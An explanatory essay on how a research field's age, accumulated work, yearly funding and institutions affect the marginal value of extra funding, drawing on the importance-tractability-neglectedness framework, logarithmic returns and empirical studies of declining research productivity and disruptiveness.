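# How the maturity of a research field affects the value of additional funding

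## What makes a research field mature, and what is marginal funding?

The maturity of a research field is how far it has developed, as shown by how long people have worked on its questions, how much work they have done, how much money they receive and what institutions they have built. Marginal funding is money added to what a field would have received anyway. Both ideas matter in philanthropy, where a foundation with a limited budget has to choose between fields of very different ages, and where some advisers hold that a dollar does more good in a field that has received little funding.

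A funder who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe can choose among fields of different maturity. Scientists and diplomats have worked on the danger of nuclear war since 1945, and biosecurity, the effort to prevent dangerous pandemics and biological attacks, also has decades of institutions behind it. AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from doing great harm, is younger and growing fast. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) describes it as a field with its own momentum, institutions, and fellowships that train newcomers. He contrasts it with subjects that hardly anyone works on yet, such as the governance of space and the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that may have experiences of their own). MacAskill thinks that people who move into these subjects will generally do more good than additional people in AI safety. But he notes that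 there are few organisations for them to join, so the subjects have little absorptive capacity, meaning they could not yet spend much money well.

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society at least roughly as radically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, a definition that goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A post-TAI cause is a problem whose main stakes arise after that change. Digital minds are an example because, as *Open strategic questions for digital minds* argues, the vast majority of them, if they ever exist, will come into being after the transition to advanced AI. Dickens, in a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, treats animal welfare after TAI the same way. The definition of TAI is vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that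 it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution, and Karnofsky himself added more concrete tests, such as whether AI could do most of the full-time jobs of 2016 at about the cost of a human worker. The rough definition is still mostly good enough for sorting causes by whether their stakes lie before or after the change.

### Four measures of maturity

People who call a field mature may mean its age (the years since its founding), its stock (all the resources it has ever received and the work they paid for), its flow (the money it receives in a year), or its institutions (permanent posts, journals, training programmes, technical standards, and a line in a government's budget). One word covers all four because they often, but not always, grow together.

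A field's age can be a poor guide to how much money has been invested in it. Research on ageing is old but poorly funded. Biologists have had theories of why animals age since the nineteenth century, yet *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, counts only a tiny number of institutes that try to prevent the causes of ageing rather than treat consequences such as cancer and stroke. Industrial AI research was young and well funded a decade ago. Karnofsky listed half a dozen large laboratories that had all started since 2010. Google had paid $500 million for one of them, DeepMind, and the funders of another, OpenAI, had committed $1 billion. He also quoted a prominent researcher's guess that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the 1950s. If the guess was right, much of the money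 invested in a field some sixty years old had arrived in about five years.

All four measures also depend on where one draws the border of the field. 80,000 Hours points out that most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other purposes. Ageing research therefore has little funding if one counts only the institutes that have ageing as their stated aim, but much more if one counts all the research that helps. A field's age also depends on what one counts as part of it. Philosophers argued about whether machines could be conscious long before anyone proposed funding work on the welfare of digital minds, so a funder can call that field decades old or a few years old, depending on which of these they treat as its beginning.

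### Stages in the life of a field

Sociologists of science have tried to describe more exactly how fields develop. Nicholas Mullins based his account on the phage group, a circle of researchers on bacterial viruses whose work contributed to molecular biology, and then applied it to schools of American sociology. *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012) describes its four stages. In the first, which Mullins came to call the normal stage, two or more established scientists have begun to see a problem in a new way, but it is only one of their interests and they may not be in touch with each other. In the network stage, groups of two or three correspond regularly, recruit one another and take on students. In the cluster stage, they become conscious of themselves as a group, normally with three or more researchers with doctorates and some graduate students, at one or a few institutions. In the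 specialty stage, the group has a regular process for training people and recruiting them into posts that institutions define as belonging to the specialty.

Most groups never get that far, in Mullins's view. Those that do have a research programme, a centre where students can train, an organiser, and access to money. Mullins did not try to explain how money reaches one group and not another, which is a pity for funders. Harvey objects more fundamentally that the model contains no mechanism for the progress of science itself, and that what a community does can be quite distinct from the state of its knowledge. Mullins's stages thus describe institutions well, but a field could pass through them while learning little.

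Alex Shneider divides a field's development into four stages by the kind of work scientists do, according to *Four Stages of Science* (2009), a physics blog's summary and critique of his paper. First-stage scientists introduce a new subject matter and a language for it, often imprecisely because they lack some of the facts they need. Second-stage scientists develop the main techniques, often by adapting methods from another discipline. Third-stage scientists produce most of the data and useful knowledge, and the difficulties they encounter may lead to a new first stage. Fourth-stage scientists organise what the others have found, pass it on and develop applications. If Shneider is right, funding a very young field will produce few usable results. It can still be worthwhile because third-stage work needs the earlier language and techniques, but a funder who judges fields by their results will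 tend to undervalue it.

The blog questions whether the labels should be applied to whole disciplines, since pure cases probably never occur. It suggests classifying individual projects and then seeing which kind is most common. Shneider's own examples come mostly from biology and chemistry in past centuries. A discipline can also stay stuck at any stage, because researchers follow funding and funding follows researchers. The number of people in a field is therefore poor evidence of its promise. This matters particularly for growing fields, where people may take growth as a sign that the work is going well.

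### Marginal and average value

Whatever stage a field has reached, its record shows the results of money already spent. The average value of funding is the good the field has done divided by everything spent on it, while the marginal value is the good one more dollar would do. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective at improving health but less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor because governments and several large foundations already pursue it vigorously. Suppose a vaccination programme has spent $100 million and saved 50,000 lives, an average of $2,000 per life. Clinics in towns were cheap to provide, but reaching villages upriver requires boats and cold boxes, so another $1 million would save 100 lives, at $10,000 each. Despite the programme's excellent record, the next dollar would do a fifth as much good as the average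 dollar spent so far.

Marginal value can also exceed the average. In another invented example, a new institute has spent $2 million on hiring staff and assembling a database but has published nothing. The average value of its funding so far is zero. The next $500,000 may be very valuable because it lets the staff use the database.

A field can be short of labour as well as money. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* gives an example with invented figures, where output is 100 times the square root of the product of labour and capital. A malaria-net programme has 10 units of labour and 100 of capital, and a programme to cut carbon emissions has 30 of each. At the margin, a unit of labour adds about 158 units of output to the net programme and 50 to the carbon programme. A unit of capital adds about 16 to the net programme and 50 to the carbon programme. If a unit of output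 is worth the same in both programmes, a job-seeker should choose nets and a donor should choose carbon, so a single score for how "crowded" each field is would mislead one of them.

The size of the gift also matters. One dollar is marginal almost anywhere, but $5 million is not marginal in a field that receives $1 million a year, and the value of the first dollar is a poor guide to the value of the last. Wiblin's post *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it* (2017) gives an extreme example. Person A believes that each additional person working to prevent some risk is ten times as useful as person B believes, yet B probably thinks humanity should put about 10,000 times as much into preventing it as A thinks it should. This is because A thinks the next recruits would be incredibly useful and the 101st hardly useful at all, whereas B thinks the problem is harder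 and expects additional work to stay useful for much longer. So a high marginal value today doesn't show how large a field should become.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe the marginal value of a dollar in a field such as AI safety directly, and advisers therefore break it into parts that they can try to estimate. According to the reference page *ITN framework*, Karnofsky developed the usual way of doing so around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours adopted. It is a product of three ratios:

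- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value of funding. "Share of the problem solved" cancels because it is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness.

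In an example with invented numbers, solving one per cent of a problem does 1,000 units of good, and a one per cent increase in the field's resources solves 0.1 per cent of the problem. The field spends $10 million a year, so an extra dollar increases its resources by 0.00001 per cent and does 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001, or 0.001, units of good. If the field spent $1 billion a year and nothing else changed, an extra dollar would do a hundredth as much good.

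A field's age can affect this calculation only through the three ratios. The other measures of maturity affect different parts of it. Yearly flow is a direct input to neglectedness, which 80,000 Hours scores by annual spending, full-time staff or active supporters. The stock of past work affects how much of the problem remains. It can also lower or raise tractability, because earlier researchers have answered the easy questions but left behind methods and data. Institutions mainly affect tractability, because doubling a budget solves little if there is nobody to hire.

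80,000 Hours uses newness only as a clue that a field is neglected. One of its rules of thumb is to ask whether a field is new or lies between two disciplines, because academia is most likely to neglect such fields. This clue is useful if others neglect the field for bad reasons, but they may have good ones. Many scientists avoid studying the causes of ageing because they believe the problem is very hard. When Dickens looked for neglected AI projects, he passed over digital sentience partly because he saw no path to solving it before transformative AI.

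A field's youth is also a weak clue to the value of more funding. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale on which two points stand for a factor of ten, and it regards a total difference of three points or less between problems as close to a tie. A young field that spends a tenth of what an old one spends gains two points, which is not enough by itself to rank it clearly above the old one. The score is even less reliable for a field that barely exists, because a percentage increase on zero is undefined. 80,000 Hours assumes that any problem already receives at least $1 million unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the scores of the youngest fields depend partly on a convention.

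An assessment can also mistakenly count a field's newness twice, once because the field receives little money and again because it presumably has easy discoveries left. 80,000 Hours warns that informal versions of the framework invite this double counting. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the organisation replaced a qualitative score for tractability with an estimate of the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. That share might be 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy and perhaps one per cent where it is slow.

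Because their units cancel, the three ratios multiply to give the value of an extra dollar by definition, so the formula alone cannot show that young fields are a better use of money. That depends on how tractability changes as a field grows. If each doubling of funding solves the same share of the problem (logarithmic returns), tractability stays constant and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the funding already in the field. Most of the argument for funding young fields depends on this assumption.

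## Why might a dollar do more in a young field?

The case for young fields depends on the claim that each doubling of resources produces roughly the same amount of progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a reason to believe this in a series of essays in 2014 and 2015. A research field contains many problems that vary widely in difficulty, and if people solve the easier ones first, later progress takes more resources.

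The argument is about problems that people need to solve only once. Cotton-Barratt contrasts research questions, which are trivial to answer a second time, with tasks such as giving every child a laptop, where the millionth laptop costs about as much as the first. Lobbying to change a law can also be a one-off problem.

### How logarithmic returns arise

Suppose a field has thirty questions whose answers are equally valuable. Ten cost $1 million each to answer, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. If researchers start with the cheapest questions, they spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each batch does the same amount of good, so a dollar spent on the first does a hundred times as much good as a dollar spent on the last.

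If the costs rise smoothly instead of in batches, the total benefit is roughly k × ln S plus a constant, where S is the amount of resources, ln is the natural logarithm and k measures how much a given percentage increase in resources is worth in that field. The marginal value of a dollar is the slope of this curve, k/S. Doubling S always adds about 0.69k of benefit but halves the value of the next dollar.

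Cotton-Barratt makes three assumptions to get this result:

- The costs of the problems spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude (powers of ten).
- Hard problems are not systematically more or less valuable to solve than easy ones.
- No single discovery is worth far more than all the others, since progress would then come in a jump.

Cotton-Barratt finds roughly logarithmic returns whether or not researchers know in advance which problems offer the most benefit for the effort. If they know the benefit and difficulty of every problem, they can start with the best ratio of benefit to effort. If they know only the difficulty, they can start with the easiest. If they know neither, they may as well work on everything at once, and they will still finish the easy problems first. The fit is worst in this last case, which he tested in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems,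 each 5 per cent harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, raising total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units should halve the value of the next unit, but in the spreadsheet it fell only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9. The discrepancy arises because researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer problems as they work through a fixed list. He doubts that this happens much in reality, because work on a field usually raises new questions. If it does happen, young fields still have an advantage, but a smaller one.

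Some fields depend on one big problem, such as building an economical fusion reactor, rather than on many projects that can be funded in order of value for money. Returns in these fields can still be logarithmic because no one knows how much a solution will cost. Someone with no idea of the cost should think it about as likely to be between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion, so each doubling of total spending adds the same chance of success. After z dollars without success, the chance that one more dollar solves the problem is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)), where y is the highest plausible cost. Suppose, for illustration, that y is $10 billion. If researchers have spent $10 million without success, another $1 million has about a 1.4 per cent chance of solving the problem, compared with about 0.04 per cent if they have already spent $1 billion.

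This reasoning depends on not knowing how much a solution will cost. If every route to fusion required a $1 billion test reactor, the first few million dollars would have almost no chance of solving the problem, and anyone who knew this should stop assuming logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about any problem that includes a large, predictable piece of work.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, calls the pattern a law only in the sense that Moore's law about computer chips is one, as a good first approximation. He expects it to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher than logarithmic, and at the end, when they may be lower. This fits Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding of a square-root pattern in new fields and a logarithmic one in mature fields.

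Under this logarithmic law, a field whose resources grow by the same percentage every year makes the same amount of progress every year, because the logarithm of its resources rises by a constant amount. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had earlier reasoned in the other direction, inferring a logarithmic law from steady progress and growing resources. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of medicine. If investment in medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, each 3 per cent increase in resources buys about 0.6 months. The value of an extra dollar then halves about every 23 years, so a funder cannot conclude from a field's steady progress that more money is as useful as it used to be.

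### Why would others leave the bargains?

A small S gives a young field an advantage only if its k is not correspondingly small. Of the usual three factors, k combines importance and tractability. Importance can differ enormously between fields, but there is some reason to expect tractability to differ less. In the model of a single problem, tractability is the probability of eventual success divided by ln(y/z). Suppose one problem has an even chance of being solved by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level, and another has an even chance only at 10,000 times. The second is half as tractable, because ln(10,000) is twice ln(100). *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* discusses this point. Anyone who claims that one cause is 100 times more tractable than another must think that the first is unusually tractable, that returns are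 far from logarithmic, or that the second has no feasible plan of attack. The last is a real possibility in a field that barely exists.

Other funders' choices are a further reason for doubt. If all funders shared the same values and judged every field correctly, they would move money around until k/S was the same everywhere. A field with a tenth of the usual resources would then have a tenth of the usual k, and its small size would be no reason to fund it. So a funder who expects better returns in a small field needs to explain why others have left good opportunities there. One explanation is that the field is new and funders have not had time to move money into it, in which case its youth directly supports the case for funding it. Another is that other funders have made a mistake.

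Other funders may also care less about the outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that someone who cares about an outcome K times more than society does should expect roughly K times the usual return from pursuing it. Society stops funding the outcome when the next project is no better than the alternatives by society's values, but that project is K times better than the alternatives by that person's values. Someone who gives animal suffering ten times the usual weight should therefore expect spending on it to be about ten times as effective as their other options, all else being equal.

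80,000 Hours was unsure how much weight to put on this result, and limited the argument to projects that society is almost willing to fund. A project that nobody else would consider may just be bad. The argument also has little to do with a field's age, since society can undervalue an old field's aims for a century. But if nobody funds the welfare of digital minds because few people care about it, a funder who does care has reason to expect good opportunities that would remain as the field matures.

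### Stock or flow?

So far S has meant "resources", which could be a field's stock or its flow. People who use the three-factor framework differ on which they use. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* measures neglectedness by the stock, whereas 80,000 Hours uses the flow. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) points out that such measures matter only as proxies for whether adding resources would lead to more promising work.

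By that test, the stock is mostly the right measure for research. Answered questions stay answered, so the cost of the next answer depends on how many questions people have already dealt with, however long ago. For recurring services, the flow is mostly the right measure. Arms treaty inspectors, for example, have to go back every year because a thorough inspection in 1995 doesn't show what a country is doing today. If this year's budget covers only half the sites, the next dollar can pay for an important inspection no matter how much past inspections cost.

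The choice can reverse a comparison between fields. Suppose, using invented figures, that an old field has received $50 million a year for 60 years, while a young field's funding has doubled every year until it reached $500 million this year, and that k is the same in both.

| | Old field | Young field |
|---|---|---|
| Spending this year (flow) | $50 million | $500 million |
| Total spent so far (stock) | $3 billion | about $1 billion |
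| Stock in ten years if spending stays level | $3.5 billion | about $6 billion |

The old field is ten times more neglected by current funding (flow), but the young field is three times more neglected by accumulated funding (stock). The next dollar therefore advances the young field three times as far if both fields do research, but does ten times as much in the old field if both provide a recurring service.

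Most real fields combine research with services. A nuclear policy institute, for example, may study how to verify the dismantling of warheads and also brief each new group of legislators. Research can also lose its value when experts retire without successors or when findings concern technology that nobody uses any more. A funder who uses the stock of past work to judge how much of a field's work is done should therefore leave out work that no longer helps. The sum of old budgets includes that work, so it will usually overstate the field's progress.

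### Research as acceleration

The stock determines how far a dollar advances research now, but somebody else might have paid for the same advance later. Most useful discoveries provide benefits year after year. If one funder doesn't pay for such a discovery, it usually comes later, so the funder makes the benefits start earlier. Exceptions include breaking a cipher to read a single urgent message, or solving a problem that must be solved before a disaster strikes.

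Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, calculates the size of this acceleration. If others will be spending R dollars a year when they reach the solution, an extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R years. In a hypothetical field with a budget of $10 million a year, an extra dollar brings it forward by about three seconds and an extra $1 million by about five weeks.

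Cotton-Barratt applies the model to nuclear fusion. He roughly guesses that annual spending is $5 billion, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of finding it by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times today's total. If the solution were certain and spending stayed at its present level, an extra dollar would bring it forward by one five-billionth of a year, which would be worth $200. But success is uncertain, and spending will probably have grown by the time it comes, so a dollar would bring it forward by less. He therefore multiplies by 0.5 ÷ ln(100), or about 0.11, and gets $22 of benefit per dollar. He thinks this is high enough to justify a more careful calculation with better numbers.

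This model divides by annual spending, whereas his model of a problem with a single funder divides by the total spent so far. The two measures rank fields in the same order if all the fields have grown steadily at the same rate, because total spending is then a fixed multiple of annual spending (about 20 times at 5 per cent growth a year). They rank fields differently when the fields have different histories, as the two in the table do.

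Following a dollar over time reconciles the measures. A dollar spent today makes the stock one dollar larger in every later year, so each year the field is ahead of where it would have been by k/S, where S is that year's stock. In the invented example, this lead is at first three times as large in the young field. If both budgets stay level, however, the young field's stock overtakes the old field's after about four and a half years, and from then on the dollar has a smaller effect in the young field. If each year's benefit is proportional to the progress made by then, the dollar does more total good in the young field when counting up to about fourteen years of benefits, and more in the old field over longer periods. If the young field's budget keeps doubling, this break-even period shrinks to about four years. The stock is therefore a good guide to the immediate effect of research funding,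 but that effect fades quickly when the field's budget is growing rapidly.

This calculation assumes that other funders don't react to the gift. They may instead join in because they see a promising new field, or give less because someone else has taken the best opportunities. Cotton-Barratt expects little reaction in the very short term and some displacement in the long term, but is unsure about the years between. Funders who give less can spend the money on something else, though the original funder may value that less.

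If early work attracts later work, the stock of existing work matters again. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report on risks that people must be ready for by some deadline, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers a field that grows in proportion to the work already done on it. Increasing the total work by 1 per cent now then keeps it 1 per cent higher at every later date, so the young field in the example would keep its threefold advantage indefinitely. He thinks this assumption is probably unrealistic, and deliberately pairs it with the opposite extreme, in which nobody reacts to earlier work. A funder comparing a small new field with a fast-growing one should therefore ask who else is likely to give, and whether a grant would make them more or less likely to do so.

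### Direction and information

Early money can also affect which questions a field goes on to study. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this course setting in an essay on when to work on reducing the risk of human extinction or comparable catastrophes. It is most valuable when most of the work is still to come. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field will spend $100 million over its lifetime and that a better research agenda would make all later work 10 per cent more useful. Adopting the agenda after the first $5 million has been spent would be worth as much as $9.5 million of extra research, while adopting it after $90 million would be worth only $1 million. Early participants in bioethics may have had this kind of influence on their field.

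If many researchers will soon enter a field, ordinary research done now is less valuable because they will answer most of the field's questions anyway. Course setting is more valuable because they may work within the framework that the first researchers chose. In a field that never grows, ordinary research is more valuable and course setting is less so, since there is hardly any later work to steer. The case for funding a young field's direction therefore depends on how much the field is expected to grow.

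Ord makes a similar argument for recruiting people into a field early. He suggests that an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. He is much less enthusiastic about early research on specific problems, because people understand distant dangers poorly. They may study the wrong risk, or work hard to solve a problem that later tools would have made easy. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. These are guesses, and Ord assumed that most of the danger lay decades away. Researchers can understand a problem better when it is closer, and a new field may concern a problem that is already close. Ord also allows that some research has to start early because it needs a long series of steps, each depending on the one before.

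One reason Ord accepts for doing specific research early is that it may show whether a risk is credible at all. A negative answer can be very valuable, even if the field produces nothing else. To invent another example, a $2 million study might persuade funders not to put $50 million into a hopeless field.

Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, gives a more general argument. Two options can have the same expected value even if one estimate rests on a million observations and the other on none. New evidence is much more likely to change the untested estimate, so testing that option is more likely to change what people do. In her example, doctors cannot tell two diseases apart. Drugs A and B cost $100 each, and each gives ten extra years of life to patients with one of the diseases and nothing to patients with the other, so both give five years on average. Drug C costs the same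 but has had only one trial. It is equally likely to give every patient two extra years or ten, so its expected benefit is six years.

On these figures, doctors should prescribe C, but they should also consider a $5,000 trial to settle how well it works. If C turns out to be the weak drug, they can return to A or B and give each patient three more years of life than C would. There is a 50 per cent chance of this, so the trial adds an average of 1.5 years per future patient. The same $5,000 would buy 50 treatments with C, for an expected 300 years of life, so the trial is the better use of the money if it guides the treatment of more than 200 future patients. (Askell puts the threshold at 2,000.) Another trial of A or B would be worth almost nothing, because doctors already know how well those drugs work.

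Askell concludes that when two options have equal expected value, it is generally better to invest in the one with less evidence behind it. She also defends this position in a book chapter, *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information* (2019). In her view, exploration is most valuable when people are very uncertain about an option's value, when they could use the answer many times, and when the information is cheap and waiting for it does little harm. Young fields usually meet the first condition but may not meet the others. A grant to a new field has little information value if its results will take thirty years to appear, or if no funder would change plans because of them. An untested project in an old field may have more, particularly if established institutions can test it quickly and large budgets depend on the result.

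## Do returns to research fall as fields grow older?

Economists and sociologists of science have looked for falling returns in the historical record, using measures such as economic growth per researcher or the influence of papers. They usually studied periods in which fields grew both older and larger. Almost none of them measured what an extra dollar achieves in a field of a given age.

### Mathematics and physics in the nineteenth century

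In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Rescher proposed that first-rate results accumulate only as the logarithm of a field's total output, while more routine results accumulate faster. Wagner-Döbler tested this on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001), using publication data to compare the number of people working in each discipline with the number of first-rate contributors. The logarithmic law fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better.

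Under the logarithmic law, an additional dollar is worth 1/100 as much in a field with 100 times the resources. Under the square-root law, it is worth 1/10 as much, because total output is proportional to the square root of resources (√S) and the value of the next dollar is therefore proportional to 1/√S.

A field may also pass from one law to the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a field follows the square-root law until it has 100 times its original resources, then the logarithmic law until it has 10,000 times. The value of an additional dollar falls to 1/10 of its starting level in the first phase and to 1/100 of that in the second, so it ends at 1/1,000 of its starting level. Under the logarithmic law throughout, it would end at 1/10,000. Extending the logarithmic curve back to the first years of such a field therefore exaggerates the advantage of funding it early, in this example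 tenfold.

Wagner-Döbler found constant or increasing returns when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, but not when he counted first-rate contributors. The relation between effort and first-rate contributors also fluctuated strongly over time, which he took as a sign that science progresses in cycles. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) describes a similar unevenness in modern data, including 143,343 entries in an archive of protein structures and almost 5.8 million submissions to data science competitions. The best result so far often stays the same for a while and then improves sharply. A funder could easily mistake such a pause for a permanent fall in returns.

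### Growth per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth rate of a technology with the number of researchers working to improve it. They call the ratio research productivity. To estimate the number of researchers, they usually divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. For diseases they counted publications or clinical trials instead, and for drugs and diseases they measured results by new drugs approved and years of life saved. The journal version of 2020 reports the same general pattern as these figures from the working paper:

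| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | rose 23-fold | fell 41-fold |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | rose 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | rose 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Cotton yields (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | rose 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | rose 9-fold | fell 5-fold |
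| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | rose 24-fold | fell 25-fold |

Cotton is the only case study in which research productivity did not fall, and only under the broader definition of research. When only seed research is counted, cotton's research productivity fell by a factor of almost four.

These figures are per researcher, not per dollar. If more funding for a field also raises salaries, the value of a dollar falls faster than the table suggests. The figures are also averages over everyone working in a given year, so they match the value of adding one researcher only if that person contributes as much as the average researcher.

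The chip figures fit the logarithmic law well. The law predicts steady progress from exponentially growing effort, and chip density doubled about every two years while the number of researchers grew exponentially. But this comparison counts every doubling as the same amount of progress. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convention, and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

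Whether returns to chip research rose or fell depends on how progress is measured. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies density by about three million. The number of researchers grew only 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a given area of chip per year as a researcher in 1971. Returns therefore rose enormously if the benefit of chips is proportional to the number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if it is proportional to the number of doublings. The choice of measure matters less for corn, because crop yields only about doubled over the period. Counting bushels instead of percentages would reduce the 52-fold decline by a factor of two at most.

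Chips also show that measuring returns per year can be misleading. Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year for chips and 5.3 per cent a year for the whole economy. But chip density was growing by 35 per cent a year, while the economy's productivity was growing by about 1.5 per cent. For each per cent of progress, research productivity therefore fell by about 0.2 per cent in chips and by more than 3 per cent in the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns were mildest for chips among the cases they studied. The annual decline was steep because the industry added many researchers and used up its ideas quickly.

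Bloom and colleagues also considered whether new technologies could make up for the decline in old ones, as electric power followed steam. If all growth came from inventing new kinds of product, research productivity for the whole economy would measure how productive that kind of invention was, and that measure fell 41-fold. They acknowledge that research on new kinds of product could have kept its productivity if it stayed small while research on existing products absorbed the whole increase in effort. They think this unlikely, since a growing population should supply more researchers of both kinds. But someone who believes that funders neglect new fields believes something similar, so the national figures don't refute the case for funding young fields.

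### Have papers become less disruptive?

Other studies use citations to assess whether new work still changes the direction of science. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) applied a measure called the CD index to 45 million papers and 3.5 million patents from six decades. A paper gets the maximum score of 1 if the later papers that cite it cite none of its references, which suggests that it has replaced the work it built on. It scores low if they usually cite its references too. Average scores fell over time in every broad field.

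Holst and colleagues, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), attribute much of the decline in disruptiveness to bad records. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, no later papers can be matched to its references, so the paper automatically scores 1. Such gaps are more common in old records, so the average falls as record-keeping improves. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adds that reference lists have grown several times longer over the past half century. A paper with 60 references is more likely than one with 10 to share a reference with the papers that cite it, even if the two are equally original.

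Park and colleagues (2025) replied to Holst's group in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, using the critics' own dataset, measure and regression. They still found a significant decline, about as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. Petersen and colleagues (2025, *Journal of Informetrics*) analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found trends "at the level of noise" after statistical controls. But larger studies that go back to 1945 found that the decline was steepest before 1995. Petersen's analysis also left out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work.

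Missing references probably don't explain the whole decline, but its true size is still uncertain. In any case, the dispute is about science as a whole in different decades. The average for 2010 includes fields founded in 1790 as well as fields founded in 1990. If scores fell in young and old fields alike, as the original paper's finding of a decline across all fields suggests, the cause may be a change throughout science, such as in how people write papers or compete for jobs.

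### Size or age?

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, compared fields by how many papers they publish a year, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected large fields to have trouble absorbing new ideas, because readers with too many papers rely on famous ones to make sense of the rest, and because new ideas that arrive at the same time compete for attention before any can spread.

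Citation patterns fitted these predictions. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers is more stable in fields that publish more papers. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is about 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. The share of papers that are highly disruptive, meaning in the top 5 per cent on a measure like the CD index, falls from 8.8 per cent in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 3.6 per cent at 10,000 and 0.6 per cent at 100,000.

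The falling percentages still imply more highly disruptive papers in larger fields, at about 88, 360 and 600 a year. Each tenfold increase in size adds roughly 250, which is close to a logarithmic pattern. Returns fall more slowly when papers need to be less disruptive to count. The share of papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it falls from 49 to 27 to 13 per cent, but their number rises from 490 to 2,700 to 13,000, or about fivefold for each tenfold increase in size. Rescher had also expected returns to fall fastest for the best results. The match is suggestive at most, since these figures combine many subjects and years, and the objections about reference lists apply here too.

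Fields usually grow as they age, so Chu and Evans tried to separate the effects of size and age. In a regression in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, a tenfold increase in papers per year raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The effect of size stayed the same when they controlled for changes that affected all subjects in a given year. On these figures, if a field grew tenfold in five years, its growth would stabilise its rankings three times as much as its ageing would.

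This test measures only how stable citations are, and stability need not be bad. Chu and Evans note that a small new field might try several approaches until it finds a fruitful one, and then grow because of it. A stable list of famous papers would then be a sign of success. Chu and Evans doubt that one set of early papers could guide a field well for many decades, but they can't rule this out.

If a field's size causes returns to fall, funders also need to know whether the problem is how much it publishes each year or how much work it has already accumulated. Chu and Evans's explanation concerns yearly output. Readers can't keep up with new papers, so a field could recover if people published less or sorted papers better. The explanation that researchers answer the easy questions first concerns accumulated work, and publishing less wouldn't bring those questions back. An old field with a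 small budget would have good prospects under the first explanation and poor ones under the second.

Returns don't fall in every growing field. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues adapted models of epidemics to describe how several fields spread as researchers recruited others. They found that the number of new publications rises as a power of the number of new authors, with increasing returns in some fields and decreasing returns in others. With a hypothetical exponent of 1.2, twice as many new authors would write 2.3 times as many papers, while an exponent of 0.8 would mean only 1.7 times as many. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur's *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (2009) followed eight fields from their beginnings to maturity and found that co-authors at first form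 a small, disconnected network, whose structure changes as the field develops. Newcomers have more potential collaborators once separate groups are in contact, which may help to explain the increasing returns.

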